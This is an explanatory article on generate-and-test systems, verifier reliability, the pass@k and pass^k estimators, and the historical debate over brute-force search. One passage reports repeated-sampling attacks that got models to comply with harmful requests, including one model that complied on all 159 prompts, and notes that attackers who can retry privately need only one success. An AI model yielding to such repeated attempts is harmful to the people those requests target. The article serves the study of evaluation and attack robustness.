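# Oracle verifiers, pass@k and generate-and-test in claims about AI capability

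## Generators, verifiers and what a capability claim counts

Generate-and-test is a problem-solving method in which a generator proposes complete answers, called candidates, and a verifier accepts or rejects each one. The method is much older than today's AI, but it became far more productive once language models could produce plausible programs and proofs in bulk and a computer could check them. Many of the most striking AI results since 2021 come from such systems, and people disagree about how to interpret them. If a system solves a hard problem on its thousandth attempt, after the verifier rejected the first 999, it isn't obvious how much of the success to attribute to the model.

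### The loop

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, as *BEAVER* (2025) formally describes. The surrounding software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker. Two runs on the same question can differ at any token and finish with different answers. When the temperature setting is 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory the answer never changes, but in practice it still does. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the variation mainly to server load. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers, which slightly changes the rounding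 errors.

This variation makes a second attempt worthwhile. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, and there are two tests. For the list 4, 9, 7 the function must return 7, and for 5, 5, 3 it must return 3. The system draws a first program, which sorts the list and returns the next-to-last entry. That gives 7 on the first list but 5 on the second, so the verifier rejects it and the system draws again. The second program sets "largest" and "second-largest" to zero, then updates them as it goes through the list. It passes both tests, so the verifier accepts it and the system submits it.

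The submitted program is wrong, since it returns 0 on −2, −8, −5 when the right answer is −5. A third draw might have produced a program that removed the duplicates, sorted the rest and worked on every list, but the loop had already stopped. A wrong candidate that the verifier accepts, like this one, is a false positive, and a right candidate that it rejects is a false negative.

Versions of the loop differ in what they do after the verifier rejects a candidate. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled each candidate independently, up to 10,000 per problem. Other systems show the model its failed attempt, perhaps with an error message, and have it revise.

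### What can serve as a verifier

Verifiers differ greatly in how reliable they are over thousands of candidates. The strongest kind compares each candidate with a known answer, but even then wording can affect the score. *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the score for one set of model outputs varied by up to 88 points on a 100-point scale under different prompt and metric settings. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes an audit of 150 recorded failures that found 16 false negatives. The larger limitation is that someone must already have solved the problem, so comparison is good for measuring a model but of little use for getting new answers from it.

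For new problems, the best verifier is a proof checker, a program that reads a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean and checks whether each step follows. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) classify it as an oracle verifier, one that never accepts a wrong candidate. This guarantee covers only the theorem as written in the formal language, which may differ from the theorem the writer intended.

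Unit tests are weaker. They run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they miss errors on inputs nobody thought to include, such as the negative numbers above. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 small Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

A model judge, a language model instructed to grade another model's output, can be nearly useless or very good. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) compared five judge designs built on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and their accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 0.97.

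Human judges and physical experiments rank last only because so few of their verdicts can be obtained for the loop; they would rank higher on authority. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls human grading the gold standard and recommends calibrating model judges against it, but warns that it is slow and expensive. An experiment can settle whether a molecule binds to its target, which no reader can do, but it may take days, use up materials and return a noisy measurement.

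### The check in use and the grade afterwards

A verifier inside the loop helps to produce the answer, and a researcher uses a grader afterwards to score what the system submitted. If the researcher's grading suite for the small task above includes the list −2, −8, −5, the submission fails. If the researcher had instead graded it with the two tests that steered the search, it would have passed, and the false positive would have gone unrecorded. Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval's tests as the verifier and a larger hidden suite as the grader, and they say that using one suite for both would have hidden the errors they found.

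A system may fairly use any check that would also be available in real use. In the APPS collection of programming problems, each problem statement includes three worked examples. Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 programs per problem, kept those that passed the three examples, and graded them on the full tests. On introductory problems, a program from the filtered pool was correct 22.78% of the time, compared with 4.14% for an unfiltered one. This gain can fairly be credited to the system because anyone with the problem statement also has the examples.

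SWE-bench, a harder case, consists of real bug reports from software projects on GitHub. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, a model tested on the Verified version receives the code and the report, and the grader runs its tests only afterwards. Some of those tests accompanied the human programmers' fix. On the Lite version, Brown and colleagues raised the share of issues an open model solved from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250, at a time when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. But the 56% counts an issue as solved if any of the 250 patches passes the repository's tests. A programmer with a new bug doesn't yet have the tests that come with a fix, and would have to choose among the 250 patches with a weaker method.

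The clearest case of inflation involves an answer key. Two methods from 2023, RCI and Reflexion, had a model review and revise its own answers, and their developers reported large gains. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues pointed out that both methods used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the key but fell to 74.7% after two rounds of revision without it. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key and fell to 41.8% without it.

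The answer key prevented right answers from being revised and allowed another guess whenever an answer was wrong. Extra guesses help a lot on a multiple-choice test. With five options and three tries, someone who guesses blindly and never repeats an option will pick the right one 60% of the time.

Some more recent work labels such results openly. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports, under the heading of oracle verification, results for a model that is told its answer is wrong but not where the error is. A small Llama model rose from 20% to 63% on GPQA, where each question has four options, but only from 7% to 12% on the AIME mathematics contest, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Eliminating wrong options probably explains a good part of the difference between these gains, but not necessarily all of it, because AIME is also harder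 for a small model.

Access to the grader can raise an agent's score even when the agent isn't obviously guessing. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents could call a tool that scored their work against the test labels. One model's pooled score was 0.923 with the tool and 0.822 without it. Excluding the runs that looked like a search for the answer lowered the 0.923 only to 0.922. This kind of help is rare outside benchmarks because, as *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes, a deployed service usually has no complete record of what the right outcome would have been.

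### Four claims about one model

Even with a sound grader, "the model can do this task" may mean four different things. Three experiments show how much these meanings differ. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a version of OpenAI's 2021 code model, on HumanEval. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, tested GLM-5 on 100 contest programming tasks. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested Qwen3.8-27B on 507 business workflows such as refunds and insurance claims.

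| Claim | Codex-S, 100 candidates | GLM-5, 3 candidates | Qwen3.8-27B, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| It solves the task at the first try (pass@1) | 37.7% | 66% | 51.7% |
| A right answer occurs among k tries (pass@k, or coverage) | 77.5% | 88% | 89.35% |
| The system submits a right answer | 44.5% | 55% or 87% | – |
| It succeeds at every one of k tries (pass^k) | – | – | 10.93% |

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that researchers too often report pass@1 from a single run, which leaves luck in the figure. Researchers estimate pass@k with a standard formula from a larger pool of samples. The metric assumes that something picks out the right candidate, and Chen and colleagues describe this selector as an "oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests". Without the oracle, when they picked the one program to which the model gave the highest average probability, the share of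 problems solved fell from 77.5% to 44.5%.

Yang and colleagues report two submission figures for GLM-5 because they tried two ways of choosing from the same candidates. When GLM-5 judged its own candidates, the system submitted 55 right answers, fewer than the model got with one attempt. In most of the lost cases, the judge returned no usable choice. When the researchers instead chose the program that passed the most public examples, the system submitted 87 right answers. This reduced the selection gap, which is coverage minus the share of right submissions, from 33 points to 1.

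The chance of succeeding every time falls quickly as trials are repeated. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance at each trial has about a 42% chance of three successes in a row. Real agents' chances of success vary from task to task, though. In the business workflows, Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 66.5%. If it had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would succeed twenty times in a row on about three tasks in 10,000. It actually did so on 47.53% of the tasks, so it does nearly half the work dependably and its failures are concentrated in the rest. Qwen3.8-27B was much less consistent, with at least one success and one failure on almost four in five tasks.

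The relevant measure of usefulness is the share of submissions that are correct, along with pass^k where a customer suffers the consequences of a failure. Pass@k is relevant to a user who can check candidates easily and needs only one that works.

Which pass rate better measures danger depends on what happens when an attempt fails. An attacker who can test each result in private and try again needs only one success, so a low pass@1 is little reassurance. If one failure exposes the attacker or ruins the materials, pass@1 is the better measure.

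Large k is most useful for scientific questions about what a model contains. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) treats pass@k at large k as a test of whether the model can ever produce a correct answer. That interpretation needs a limit on k. Brown and colleagues note that a model which gives every sequence a nonzero probability would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples, and nobody would call that a capability. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a run of failures doesn't prove the model can't do the task, and that pass@k neither predicts nor bounds what the model could do after further training.

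### Bare model and system

The bare model is the trained model alone, giving one answer without outside tools or checks. The system is the model together with its sampling, tools, verifier and selection rule. Most published scores for "agents" measure systems, and the software around the model, often called a scaffold or harness, can change them a great deal. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, the same model can look competent under one scaffold and helpless under another. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the researchers raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 93 to 99 of the 100 programming tasks just by installing a numerical library that its programs needed. The maintainers of SWE-bench set up a separate leaderboard with one minimal scaffold for every model, because the main one mixes simple loops with systems that make several attempts and review them. Even the minimal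 version measures a small system, since the model can still run commands and react to the results.

A striking result from a system with a verifier doesn't show how much the verifier added to what the bare model would have done, or how the system would perform on tasks that have no verifier. Yang and colleagues' mathematics problems, which came with no examples to test candidates against, are a small illustration of the second point. The model Qwen3-Next had a right answer among its candidates for 38 of the 60 problems, but when it judged the candidates itself, it submitted a right answer for only 30, one fewer than it had solved with a single attempt.

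## How pass@k is computed and what it leaves out

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a certain problem at each attempt, and its attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The benefit of repeated sampling depends on p, the chance that a single sample passes the tests. Chen and colleagues give three HumanEval problems on which this chance was 90%, 17% and 0.5% for Codex, the model on which Codex-S is based. Ten attempts raise the chance of at least one pass to 84% on the second problem, but a hundred attempts raise it to only 39% on the third. A benchmark's pass@k is the average, over all its problems, of the chance that at least one of k samples passes.

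### Estimating it from a pool of samples

Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from samples. They could draw k samples per problem and count the problems with at least one success, but that result varies a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger pool of n samples per problem (n was 200), counted the c correct ones, and computed

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

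where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain nothing but failures. Any such group is itself a fair run of k independent attempts, so its chance of containing only failures is (1 − p)^k. Averaging over all the groups leaves that expected value unchanged. The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the experiment its average is the true pass@k.

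If two of ten samples are correct and k is 5, there are 252 possible groups of five, and 56 of them contain no correct sample. The estimate is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the first formula instead gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 67.2%. The results differ because the estimator draws five different samples, so each failure drawn leaves fewer in the pool, and the chance of five failures is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6. The second calculation multiplies 8/10 by itself five times, as if the same failed sample could be drawn again.

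The estimator is better because the shortcut is too low on average. If p is 0.2, the right answer is 67.2%, which the shortcut gives when exactly two of ten samples succeed. But an experimenter will often see one success or three, and the shortcut's errors don't cancel out. Going from two successes to none lowers its result from 67% to 0, while going from two to four raises it only to 92%. Over many repetitions with p = 0.2, the shortcut averages 59.4% and the estimator averages 67.2%.

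By this measure, Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100, while GPT-3 solved none. The best sampling temperature also changed with k. For a smaller version of Codex, it was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for 100, because pass@k rewards variety and doesn't penalise the extra failures it brings. Pass@1 and pass@100 scores reported side by side may therefore come from the same model at different temperatures.

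### Why pass@1 does not determine pass@k

If Codex had had the same 28.8% chance of solving every HumanEval problem, four attempts per problem would have been enough to pass 70% of them. It needed far more because its chances varied so much from problem to problem. As an extreme example, suppose one model has p = 0.1 on every problem, and another has p = 1 on a tenth of the problems and p = 0 on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 10%, but the first model's pass@100 is 99.997%, while the second's is still 10%.

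Something close to this happens with current models. On the 507 business workflows, Li and colleagues ran every model twenty times per task:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Tasks never solved | Tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 106 | 241 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 147 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 31 | 68 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 score nearly the same with one attempt per task, but with twenty attempts Kimi-K3 leads by 23 points. It also overtakes Claude Opus 5, which is comfortably ahead of it with one attempt. Kimi-K3 succeeds occasionally on almost every task, while GPT-6 Astra tends to solve a given task either reliably or never.

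*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a measure that shows this directly. Cover@τ is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. The first imaginary model above has a Cover@0.05 of 100% and a Cover@0.5 of 0%, while the second scores 10% on both, so their ranking reverses between the two thresholds.

### Coverage over thousands of samples

The best-known measurements at large k come from Brown and colleagues. They drew 10,000 samples per problem from two Llama 3 models on four tasks: GSM8K; MATH, which has harder word problems; MiniF2F-MATH, where the model writes a proof for Lean to check; and CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. On a fifth task, SWE-bench Lite, they used another open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, and stopped at 250 attempts per problem because each attempt is a whole session of reading and editing a codebase.

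Coverage rose steadily with more attempts on all five tasks, and on each one the weaker models eventually passed GPT-4o's single-attempt score. Some of the steepest gains came from very small models. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. But none of the Pythia models solved any CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect this is because Pythia saw less code in training.

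They found that a simple curve fits most of these results:

coverage ≈ exp(a·k^b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model and task, and both are negative when coverage rises towards 100%. The fit is poor in places, most obviously on MiniF2F-MATH. On SWE-bench Lite, coverage was 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. A curve of this form through those two points gives 27% at five attempts, where the measured value was 29.6%. If every issue had had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, five attempts would already have solved 58%.

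On the two word-problem sets, which have no automatic checker, selection by majority voting and reward models stopped improving at around 100 samples, while coverage kept rising. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the issues had tests that could give different outcomes for the same patch, but leaving those issues out produced similar results.

### Why the average follows a power law

When coverage is high, the share of unsolved problems on the fitted curve falls roughly as a power of k, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by about the same number. This is odd because the chance of failure on any single problem is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially and should therefore approach zero much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to averaging over problems.

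Suppose p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a large benchmark. The average of (1 − p)^k, the chance that all k attempts fail, is then 1/(k + 1), so 10% of problems remain unsolved after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. For a single problem with p = 0.5, the chance of failure is already down to 0.2% after 9 attempts. The benchmark's unsolved rate falls more slowly because the problems left after k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k. The chance of failure on each of these still falls exponentially with more attempts, but it has not fallen far by attempt k, and it falls even more slowly for the problems with the smallest p.

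In general, the share of failures at large k depends only on how many problems have a p close to zero. If their density there is about C·p^(b−1), for positive constants C and b, then the share of failures is about C·Γ(b)·k^(−b), where Γ(b) is a constant that depends only on b. This is because (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp) when p is small, and averaging e^(−kp) over that density gives the factor k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, if the share of failures follows a power law in k, the density near zero must have this form.

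They checked the explanation against Brown and colleagues' samples from Pythia models on 128 MATH problems, and against repeated attempts to get commercial and open models to comply with 159 harmful requests. The failure rate on each item fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average failure rate followed a power law for every model except an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, for which it fell faster than any power law. The attack on that model succeeded on all 159 prompts within the sampling budget, so there were no nearly impossible prompts to slow the fall in the average. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves more generally that the failure rate falls faster than any power of k when the density of problems drops fast enough near p = 0.

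So the slope of a coverage curve depends on the benchmark's choice of problems as well as on the model. It can also change with training. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, analysed a simple linear model whose exponent can be calculated exactly. More training data made the curve steeper, up to a limit set by the difficulty of the problems. If language models behave similarly, the slope measured on one model is a poor guide to the slope for its better-trained successor.

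### How far to trust a curve

Running 10,000 attempts per problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers often run a few dozen and extrapolate the curve. For example, the rough SWE-bench Lite curve above would reach 76% at 10,000 attempts, but that estimate is unreliable.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems with fitting a straight line to a pass@k curve on logarithmic axes. The estimates at different values of k come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The power law may also hold only at large k. If the failure rate is the sum of a large term that shrinks quickly and a small one that shrinks slowly, a short experiment mostly measures the first, but the second determines the failure rate at large k. Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a distribution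 of problem difficulties and draw more samples on the hardest problems. Their predictions were much closer to the measured results, but the method assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't apply to systems that learn from their failed attempts.

A more basic limit applies to every method of this kind. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that the pooled success counts from n attempts per problem do not, in general, determine pass@k for any k above n, however many problems the benchmark has. Suppose the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving one problem on each attempt, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of solving another. With 16 attempts, both problems will almost always show zero successes. With 1,000 attempts, the model would solve the first at least once 63% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Adding more problems to the benchmark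 gives a better estimate of the share that show zero successes in 16 attempts, but not of how many of those are like the first problem and how many are like the second.

They measured the effect using Brown and colleagues' data, by working out what 16 attempts per problem would have revealed. For the larger Llama 3 model on CodeContests, the counts were compatible with a pass@1,000 from 22% to 50%; the estimate from the full data was 29%. On MATH the range was 92% to almost 100%. The highest failure rate in that range was over 2,600 times the lowest, which matters a lot if the "success" is a rare and harmful output. With 64 attempts per problem, both ranges were at most about a tenth of a percentage point wide. The approach that Kazdan and colleagues favour somewhat overstated the failure rate in three of the four cases. On GSM8K it understated the failure rate by a factor of at least 85,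 because a single very hard problem accounted for nearly all of it.

Even within the measured range, choosing k from a pass@k curve takes more data than estimating each point on it. The point that looks best may look best by luck, so the margin of error has to hold at every point at once. Sarkar and Baichoo's *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) mainly studies systems that keep the candidate with the highest verifier score, but its method also covers pass@k. For 100 questions and every k up to 64, 6,400 answers give an unbiased estimate of each point. Guaranteeing the whole curve to within about 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 192,000 answers with a standard design and took 79,133 with the paper's method. The usual alternative, resampling the answers already collected, was only slightly less reliable than its nominal 95%. Its bands missed part of the true curve in 58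 of 925 trials, where about 46 would be expected.

### What blind guessing would score

When k is large, lucky guesses can also produce a high score. On AIME, a program that picks a whole number from 0 to 999 at random has a p of 1/1,000 on each problem. Its pass@1 is only 0.1%, but its pass@100 is 9.5%, its pass@1,000 is 63%, and its pass@10,000 is 99.995%.

A benchmark can therefore be hard to guess in one attempt and easy in several thousand, so the fair baseline for a pass@k score is blind guessing with k attempts. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives auditors a guessability scale on which an expected pass rate below about 10% counts as a minimal problem. That threshold is reasonable for pass@1, but a task that blind guessing solves 1% of the time would get the same rating, and a hundred guesses at each would solve about 63% of such tasks.

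Real models don't guess uniformly, so this baseline doesn't show how much of a given score is luck. To investigate this, Brown and colleagues read 105 of the worked solutions behind correct GSM8K answers from the smaller Llama 3 model, and found that the reasoning was sound in more than 90% of them. Of the 15 from problems the model solved in at most a tenth of its attempts, 11 were sound, one was not, and three were for a problem with a wrong answer key. The smaller model received credit for that problem because it matched the wrong key, while the larger Llama model never matched it in 10,000 attempts and was counted as failing.

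This is good evidence that the GSM8K results are mostly not luck. It is much weaker evidence about Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH, because the hand check didn't include that model. A tiny model that has learned which short answers are common could guess many of the answers correctly in 10,000 tries.

### When every attempt has to succeed

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, for work such as customer service. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the task's pass^k is p^k, and a benchmark's pass^k is the average over its tasks. An agent with p = 0.9 has a pass^8 of only 43%, although its pass@8 is practically 100%.

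If c of n attempts succeed, the unbiased estimate of the probability that k attempts all succeed is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k attempts that contain no failure. The shortcut, (c/n)^k, overestimates this probability on average. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten attempts, only nine of the 45 possible groups of eight avoid the single failure, so the unbiased estimate is 20%, while the shortcut gives 0.9^8, or 43%. When the agent's true success rate is 0.9, the true probability is 43%. Over many repetitions of the ten attempts, the unbiased estimator averages that value, while the shortcut averages 55%.

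Li and colleagues used the shortcut anyway, because the unbiased version gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes and so can't distinguish between models on hard tasks. The shortcut raised their scores. They report a pass^20 of 17.6% for Kimi-K3, but that model succeeded all twenty times on 68 of the 507 tasks, or 13.4%. For Qwen3.8-27B they report 10.93%, and the direct count is 7.5%.

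For a given average p, pass^k is higher when p varies across tasks, as it did for Claude Opus 5 on the business workflows. In 2024, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on tasks with simulated retail customers. It completed about 61% of the tasks on a single try and about 25% on all eight of eight tries. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, the second figure would have been about 2%.

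Both measures also need every attempt to start from the same state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the two estimators are valid when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. If an agent refunds the wrong order on its first try, the second try starts with a different database and may be harder or impossible. Li and colleagues restored the database and opened a separate session before every attempt. A real shop can't do that, so a pass@20 measured this way doesn't mean that an agent retrying there would succeed within 20 attempts.

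### What to ask of a reported pass@k

The most useful detail is how many attempts the researchers made per problem. If they made fewer than k, the result is a forecast, and Singh and Singh recommend publishing it with the full range of values the data allow. It also matters whether the attempts were independent, and whether the researchers reset the environment between them and used the same temperature at every k.

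A pass@k score at a single k can mislead even when it is measured correctly. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve, from k = 1 to 256 in its experiments, because further training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Alongside the headline pass@k, a reader should want at least pass@1 and the score of blind guessing at the same k.

Pass@k also leaves out cost, which should include the failed attempts. In Brown and colleagues' comparison on SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6% of the issues, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o cost $39 in total and solved 24%. That is about 12 cents per solved issue for DeepSeek's model and 54 cents for GPT-4o. But the 12 cents doesn't include the cost of choosing among the five patches, which could easily make DeepSeek's model more expensive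 than GPT-4o.

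## Blind search, guided search and the charge of brute force

A system that generates 10,000 candidates and discards nearly all of them can be accused of brute force, meaning that it succeeded through the number of its attempts, without much understanding of the problem. Researchers were arguing about this decades before language models. Whether the accusation is fair depends on how much searching the generator makes unnecessary, which can be calculated in simple cases.

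### The Logic Theorist and the British Museum

In 1956 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. They contrasted it with a method they called the British Museum algorithm, after the monkeys at typewriters who would eventually reproduce every book in the museum. That method starts from the axioms and lists everything that follows in one step, then in two steps, until the wanted theorem turns up. It will eventually find a proof if there is one, but the list grows so fast that only the shortest proofs can be found in practice.

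The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem. To prove B, it could look for a known statement of the form "A implies B" and then try to prove A. This let it skip most of the axioms' consequences that were irrelevant to B, but it could miss a proof that existed. It proved 38 of the 52 theorems it was given.

Hubert Dreyfus pointed out in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that a later program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without heuristics, the rules of thumb that steer a search. Wang's program systematically split each logical formula into simpler ones until each was plainly true or plainly not. Logicians already understood these formulas so well that the program needed hardly any search.

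### How DENDRAL moved the test forward

DENDRAL, a program that a group at Stanford began in 1965, identified molecules from their chemical formulas and mass spectra. A mass spectrum lists the masses of the fragments a molecule breaks into and the abundance of each. DENDRAL's generator could list every possible arrangement of the atoms exactly once. The original version printed the whole list without using the spectrum.

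The developers then added a planner, which read the spectrum first and listed required and forbidden parts. Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum give the example of 3-octanone in *Heuristic DENDRAL*. This compound is a ketone, so it contains a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen atom, a pair with a mass of 28. Ketones tend to break on either side of this pair, and the pair can stay with either fragment. The planner therefore looks for two peaks that add up to the molecule's mass plus 28. The mass of 3-octanone is 128, and its spectrum has strong peaks at 57 and 99, which add up to 156. From a few more peaks, the planner inferred that a two-carbon group sat on one side of the pair. The formula allows 698 stable molecules without rings, and the generator produced only three of them, including the right one.

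DENDRAL still tested the remaining candidates at the end by predicting each one's spectrum and comparing it with the measured one. According to *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993), the developers put as much as they could into the planner, but the chemical theory generally couldn't be used to rule much out without a complete molecule.

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Interpretation of Low-Resolution Mass Spectra*, by Buchs, Delfino and colleagues, describes a version of the program for one family of compounds, the amines, that left out the final test and put all the theory into the planner. In trials on 91 spectra, the final list always included the right molecule. For tri-n-hexylamine, the program cut 2,156,010 possible molecules to 240, or to one when it also used nuclear magnetic resonance data.

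The amine program shows that the line between generator and verifier is partly a design choice. If it had generated all two million molecules and then applied the same rules to each, it would have ended with the same 240. An observer would probably have called that version brute force and credited the verifier, although both versions contain the same chemistry. Applying the rules first saves a lot of computing, but it also makes mistakes harder to notice, because a bad rule removes the right molecule before anyone sees it. Buchanan and colleagues acknowledged this risk. When a run failed, they asked chemists how they would have solved the problem, then changed the program.

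### Lighthill on explosion, Dreyfus on insight

The mathematician James Lighthill gave a gloomy account of AI research in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which Britain's Science Research Council had commissioned. He singled out one general cause of disappointment, the combinatorial explosion. A problem with 20 steps and ten choices at each step has 10^20 possible paths. A computer ten times as fast can search only one step deeper in the same time, so faster hardware helps very little.

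Lighthill accepted that heuristics could contain the combinatorial explosion, and he called DENDRAL an excellent example. But he defined a heuristic program as one that stores a large amount of human experience with the type of problem. On that view, when guided search succeeds, most of the credit belongs to the people who supplied the guidance. This is a fair description of DENDRAL. Lindsay and colleagues recount that a chemist worked with the programmers almost daily, and that the team kept asking what knowledge the experts had that the program lacked.

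Dreyfus, a philosopher, had made a related objection about chess. He quoted a player thinking aloud, who first noticed that an enemy rook was undefended and then worked through particular moves and replies. Dreyfus called noticing the rook "zeroing in" and working through the moves "counting out", and argued that programs could do only the counting. He challenged the suggestion that zeroing in is just fast, unconscious counting. If the unconscious process is fast and accurate, he asked, why does the player switch to slow, conscious counting before finding the best move? And if it isn't, why would a conscious version of the same process do better?

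Dreyfus found the same gap in the General Problem Solver, the successor to the Logic Theorist. Newell, Shaw and Simon described a planning method for logic problems that required the programmers to sort twelve rules into eight essential and four inessential ones before the program ran. Dreyfus wrote that without such preparation, search is "merely a blind muddling through".

The mathematician Seymour Papert replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none could exist. Later programs support Papert on this point. A neural network can now pick out promising chess moves without first listing what follows from each, which is close to what Dreyfus meant by zeroing in. But Dreyfus was right that search in a large space needs something like zeroing in.

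### Deep Blue

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined about 200 million positions per second, or 36 billion in three minutes. Newell and Simon had estimated that grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred positions. In the 1970s they had also wrongly thought that brute-force chess was an unpromising line of research.

Even so, Deep Blue searched selectively. A chess position offers roughly 35 legal moves, so 36 billion positions would cover only about seven moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. Deep Blue typically reached about twelve, largely through alpha-beta pruning. Once the program has found one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it already has, it doesn't need to examine the other replies. Deep Blue also lacked an oracle verifier, because few lines of play reach checkmate within twelve moves.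 It had to score unfinished positions with a formula, and its designers tried to include every consideration they could find in chess books.

Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, recalls that many chess researchers took Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov badly. They had spent years building human understanding into programs, and they objected that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played. Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, thinks they drew the wrong lesson. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about science and computing, replies that Deep Blue was a hybrid, a triumph of expert knowledge as well as of search. Deep Blue's design supports Nielsen on this point, though its expert knowledge would not have beaten Kasparov without its speed.

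AlphaZero, a later system from the AI company DeepMind, better shows how much knowledge helps in chess. As Nielsen notes, it had no hand-built features and started with only the rules. It played against itself to train a network that suggests moves and scores positions. It then beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

### The case for blind variation

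In another tradition, blind search is the source of all new knowledge. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that creative thought works like natural selection. Both need a way to produce variations, a way to select among them and a way to preserve the ones selected. He called a variation blind if it was produced without advance knowledge that it would succeed. Blind variation doesn't have to be random. A radar that sweeps the sky in a fixed order is blind in this sense until it receives an echo. Campbell knew that people usually search in a far more directed way, but he held that their shortcuts came from earlier rounds of variation and selection.

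The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in the 1970s that generate-and-test can explain intelligence without relying on an intelligent component inside the mind, which would itself need explaining. This works when the generator and the tester are both simple. If the generator is clever, an earlier process of the same kind may explain how it became so.

Language models fit this story only loosely. Training calculates which small change to the network would improve the model's predictions and makes that change, rather than trying random changes and keeping the good ones.

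Sutton argues from 70 years of AI research that building human knowledge into a program helps at first but later holds it back, while search and learning keep improving as computing gets cheaper. He recommends building in only methods that let a system find things out for itself.

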